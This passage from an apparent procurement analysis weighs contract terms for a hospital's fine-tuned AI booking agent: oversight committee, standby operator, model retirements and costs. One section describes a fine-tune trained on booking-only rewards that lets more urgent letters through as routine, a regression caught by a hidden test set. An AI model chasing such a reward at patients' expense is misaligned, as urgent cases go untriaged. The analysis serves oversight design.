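| Standby operator | A second firm, on another host, books 5% of routine letters and can take over in 24 hours, for up to 150 days | About 45 letters a day would expose a broken connection; routine letters can wait a day; 150 days is fund law's interim limit | Car-loan servicing; the live share is new |
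| Return of assets | The hospital owns the host account, the fine-tuned model and the training material. It cuts off a dismissed operator within 1 hour, and the operator certifies deletion of other copies within 30 days | Changing credentials takes minutes; backups need time to expire | Fund custodians; deletion is new |

The numbers depend on how many letters the hospital receives. A hospital with 100 letters a day would need a trial run of 140 days to see as many urgent ones, so it would have to rely more on past cases.

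### What suppliers and public buyers already accept

Several of these terms resemble clauses that public buyers have drafted. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for US federal agencies, published one such draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, in March 2026. Under this draft, the government would own any fine-tuned model made for it, and the contractor would have to delete its copies afterwards and certify the deletion. The government could suspend the system until the contractor fixed performance problems, and could test it with secret benchmarks.

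GSA revised the draft in June after industry objected. Under the revision, a contractor would not have to disclose model weights, source code or trade secrets (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). A fine-tuner could well call its grading rules a trade secret, so the hospital's contract has to name them explicitly. The revised draft also asks for activity logs that don't capture the government's data. Such a log could not show that the agent had missed an urgent letter, so the hospital would need to keep its own record of the letters and the agent's decisions.

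European buyers could ask to see more by adapting the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a working document that provides for a stop button, a description of the training data, and audits with staff interviews and site visits. The buyer can audit once a year or after a substantial modification. It pays the auditor and normally the supplier's reasonable costs, but owes the supplier nothing if the audit finds a breach. The hospital could copy this payment arrangement, which gives an honest operator less reason to resist an audit.

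Neither public body asks for a right to approve each release. GSA's revised draft requires 30 days' notice of a planned material change, and the Commission's clauses require the supplier to repeat its own assessment after a substantial modification. Of all the terms, an operator is therefore most likely to refuse an approval right or charge extra for it. The hospital could make this right easier to accept by paying the operator's costs whenever the committee misses a deadline, while the release stays on hold.

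Termination without cause is less unusual. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes commercial terms that let an Anthropic customer leave at any time by giving notice and let Anthropic leave on 30 days' notice. It also quotes a clause that lets Anthropic suspend service without liability if one of its own vendors cuts it off. A contract between the hospital and the operator can't remove the risk that Anthropic will end or suspend service.

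The committee also has to be able to meet at short notice. If an update materially reduces what a service can do, OpenAI gives the customer five business days to decide whether to leave, followed by 30 days' notice. A committee that met monthly would usually miss the five-business-day deadline.

The operator can't recover much from the developer if something goes wrong. An older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* caps most liability at the previous 12 months' fees, and its protection against infringement claims doesn't cover claims arising from a customer's fine-tuning. The legal commentary on Mondaq suggests negotiating some rights directly with the developer, such as access for audits, but says this may not always be feasible. A single hospital group would probably have too little leverage to get them.

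### The developer retires the base version

Thirty days' notice is short but realistic. DigitalOcean's *Model Support Policy* gives customers 14 days, and Databricks' *AI models maintenance policy* gives 30 or 90. For models launched since 7 September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle* generally gives 45 days or six months. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists six announcements since December 2025 that gave 60 to 62 days, so customers should plan around the company's minimum of 60. Under GSA's revised draft, suppliers would give only 30 days' notice before replacing a model.

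In the hospital's case, the main host and the standby's host both retire the version on the same day.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Both hosts announce that the version will stop on day 30 |
| 1 | The operator tells the committee and starts to retrain on a newer version |
| 15 | The operator delivers the new release, its training data and its grading rules |
| 25 | The committee finishes its tests and the trial run begins |
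| 30 | The old version stops |
| 39 | The trial run ends |
| 44 | The committee approves the new release |

The contract fails here because the hospital has no approved agent for 14 days. Booking 900 letters a day by hand, at 10 minutes each, takes 150 hours of work a day, or about 20 people. At $40 an hour, that costs $6,000 a day and $84,000 over the 14 days. If the hospital can find only eight extra people, they will book 360 letters a day and the backlog will reach 7,560 letters by the end. Nurses could still read every letter for signs of urgency, but routine patients would wait up to two weeks longer for a booking.

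The standby would solve the problem if its host kept the old version longer. Microsoft, for example, plans to run fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 until 14 October 2027, nine months after OpenAI stops. But the standby's copy must exist before the notice arrives, because some hosts, such as AWS, stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs on a version once its retirement period begins.

Some hosts avoid an interruption by switching customers to another model. If a developer gives too little notice, Databricks may temporarily redirect requests to a similar version at the same price. When two versions of GPT-4o retired on 31 March 2026, Microsoft automatically moved standard deployments to GPT-5.1. A hospital moved this way would still get its bookings, but from a model its committee had never approved. Microsoft lets customers turn off automatic upgrades, so that the service stops when the model retires.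 The hospital's contract should require that setting, because staff will notice immediately if the agent stops but may not notice if its model changes.

A provisional approval would close most of the gap. The new release has passed its tests by day 25, so it could start work on day 30 with human sign-off. Checking 900 drafts a day at a minute each would take 15 hours a day and cost $8,400 over the 14 days. The operator could instead keep a tested successor ready for perhaps $150,000 a year. The successor would then need only the trial run and the decision, and could be approved by day 20. Some of that money would be wasted, however. Microsoft names an official replacement only 90 to 120 days before a model retires, because an earlier choice might no longer be the best model available.

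Human sign-off is probably the better choice for this hospital. Sign-off would not be enough with 14 days' notice, because the operator needs 25 days to train and test a replacement.

### A better booker that misses urgent letters

At 9:00 on a Monday, the operator submits a new fine-tune that books 940 letters a day without help, up from 900. By 11:00 the committee's software has run it on a hidden test set that includes 1,000 past letters nurses had marked as urgent. The current release flags 985 of them and the new one flags 960. The new release fails because of this 2.5 percentage point drop, regardless of how many letters it books. The duty member tells the operator at 11:05, and the current release keeps running.

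A single overall score would have hidden the problem. In an ordinary day's 1,000 letters, the new release makes about 40 more bookings than the old one and misses only 0.5 more urgent letters on average. Checking live work would have been a slow way to find the problem. A nurse who reread a random tenth of the routine bookings would find a missed urgent letter about every 12 days with the new release and every 33 days with the old one. If she needed three months to be sure of the change, the agent would by then have treated about 45 more urgent patients as routine than with the old release.

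At 14:00 the committee's analyst finds a likely cause in the grading rules. The operator rewarded the model for each completed booking and gave it nothing for passing a letter to a nurse, so training favoured booking. The operator agrees to also reward the model for correctly passing letters to a nurse, and delivers a new version ten days later. The refusal delays the improvement by those ten days. During that time staff book 40 more letters a day by hand, which costs about $2,700 in total.

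GSA's revised draft would give a customer less protection. It would require a supplier to report a change that weakened safeguards within seven days of identifying it, but a supplier that measured only bookings might never identify it. The hospital's test is also limited, because it contains only letters that nurses recognised as urgent and so can't show how the agent handles the kinds of urgent letter that nurses miss.

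### A supplier buys the operator

A company that sells scans to the hospital agrees to buy the operator. The agent books 100 scans a day and sends 15 of them to that company's centres, which charge $300 per scan. If it sent 20, the company would take in another $1,500 a day, or about $550,000 a year, which is nearly half of the operator's entire $1.2 million fee.

The operator tells the committee on day 1, and the committee freezes new releases. On day 3 it votes on the new owner. Both managers want to keep the operator, perhaps because the buyer has offered cheaper scans, and one independent member agrees. The vote is three to two in favour, but the committee has not approved the new owner because two of the three independent members voted against.

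The standby takes a quarter of the letters on day 14 and all of them on day 30. When the deal closes on day 45, the contract ends automatically, and the hospital cancels the operator's remaining credentials within the hour. The standby then runs the service for up to 150 days while the hospital chooses a permanent operator.

Paying two full fees from day 30 to day 45 costs an extra $50,000, and choosing and connecting a new operator might cost another $120,000. During the interim months the standby is running the service, so the hospital has no backup operator, and a second failure would leave it with only its own staff.

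The committee could reasonably have kept the operator if replacing it had been harder. The approved release can't change without the committee's consent, and two weeks of bookings would normally reveal a shift from 15% to 20%. The committee would have much more trouble stopping the new owner from using what the operator's staff already know, such as waiting times and which doctors refer the most patients.

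The hospital can borrow two restrictions. GSA's drafts forbid contractors from using the government's data in their own sales or strategy. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* bar a subcontractor's assigned staff from doing similar work for another AI lab at the same time without written permission. The hospital could similarly keep the operator's staff away from the buyer's sales team. But the contract offers little protection against informal disclosure, because the hospital could rarely prove that a salesperson had used a waiting time mentioned in conversation.

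### The yearly bill

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Operator's fee | $1,200,000 |
| Committee's pay, analyst, tests and insurance | $250,000 |
| Standby operator | $200,000 |
| Total with the agent | $1,650,000 |
| Booking the same letters by hand | $2,190,000 |

Without oversight or a standby, the agent would save the hospital $990,000 a year. With them it saves $540,000, so the hospital is giving up nearly half of its saving for protection it may seldom use. A permanently ready successor would reduce the saving further, to $390,000.

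A hospital with a fifth of the letters, paying a fifth of the operator's fee, would save only $198,000 before paying for oversight. The committee alone could cost more than that, since testing a release takes about as much work for a small hospital as for a large one. Small hospitals would therefore have to share a committee and a standby, and sharing would lower their costs only if they also agreed to use the same release.
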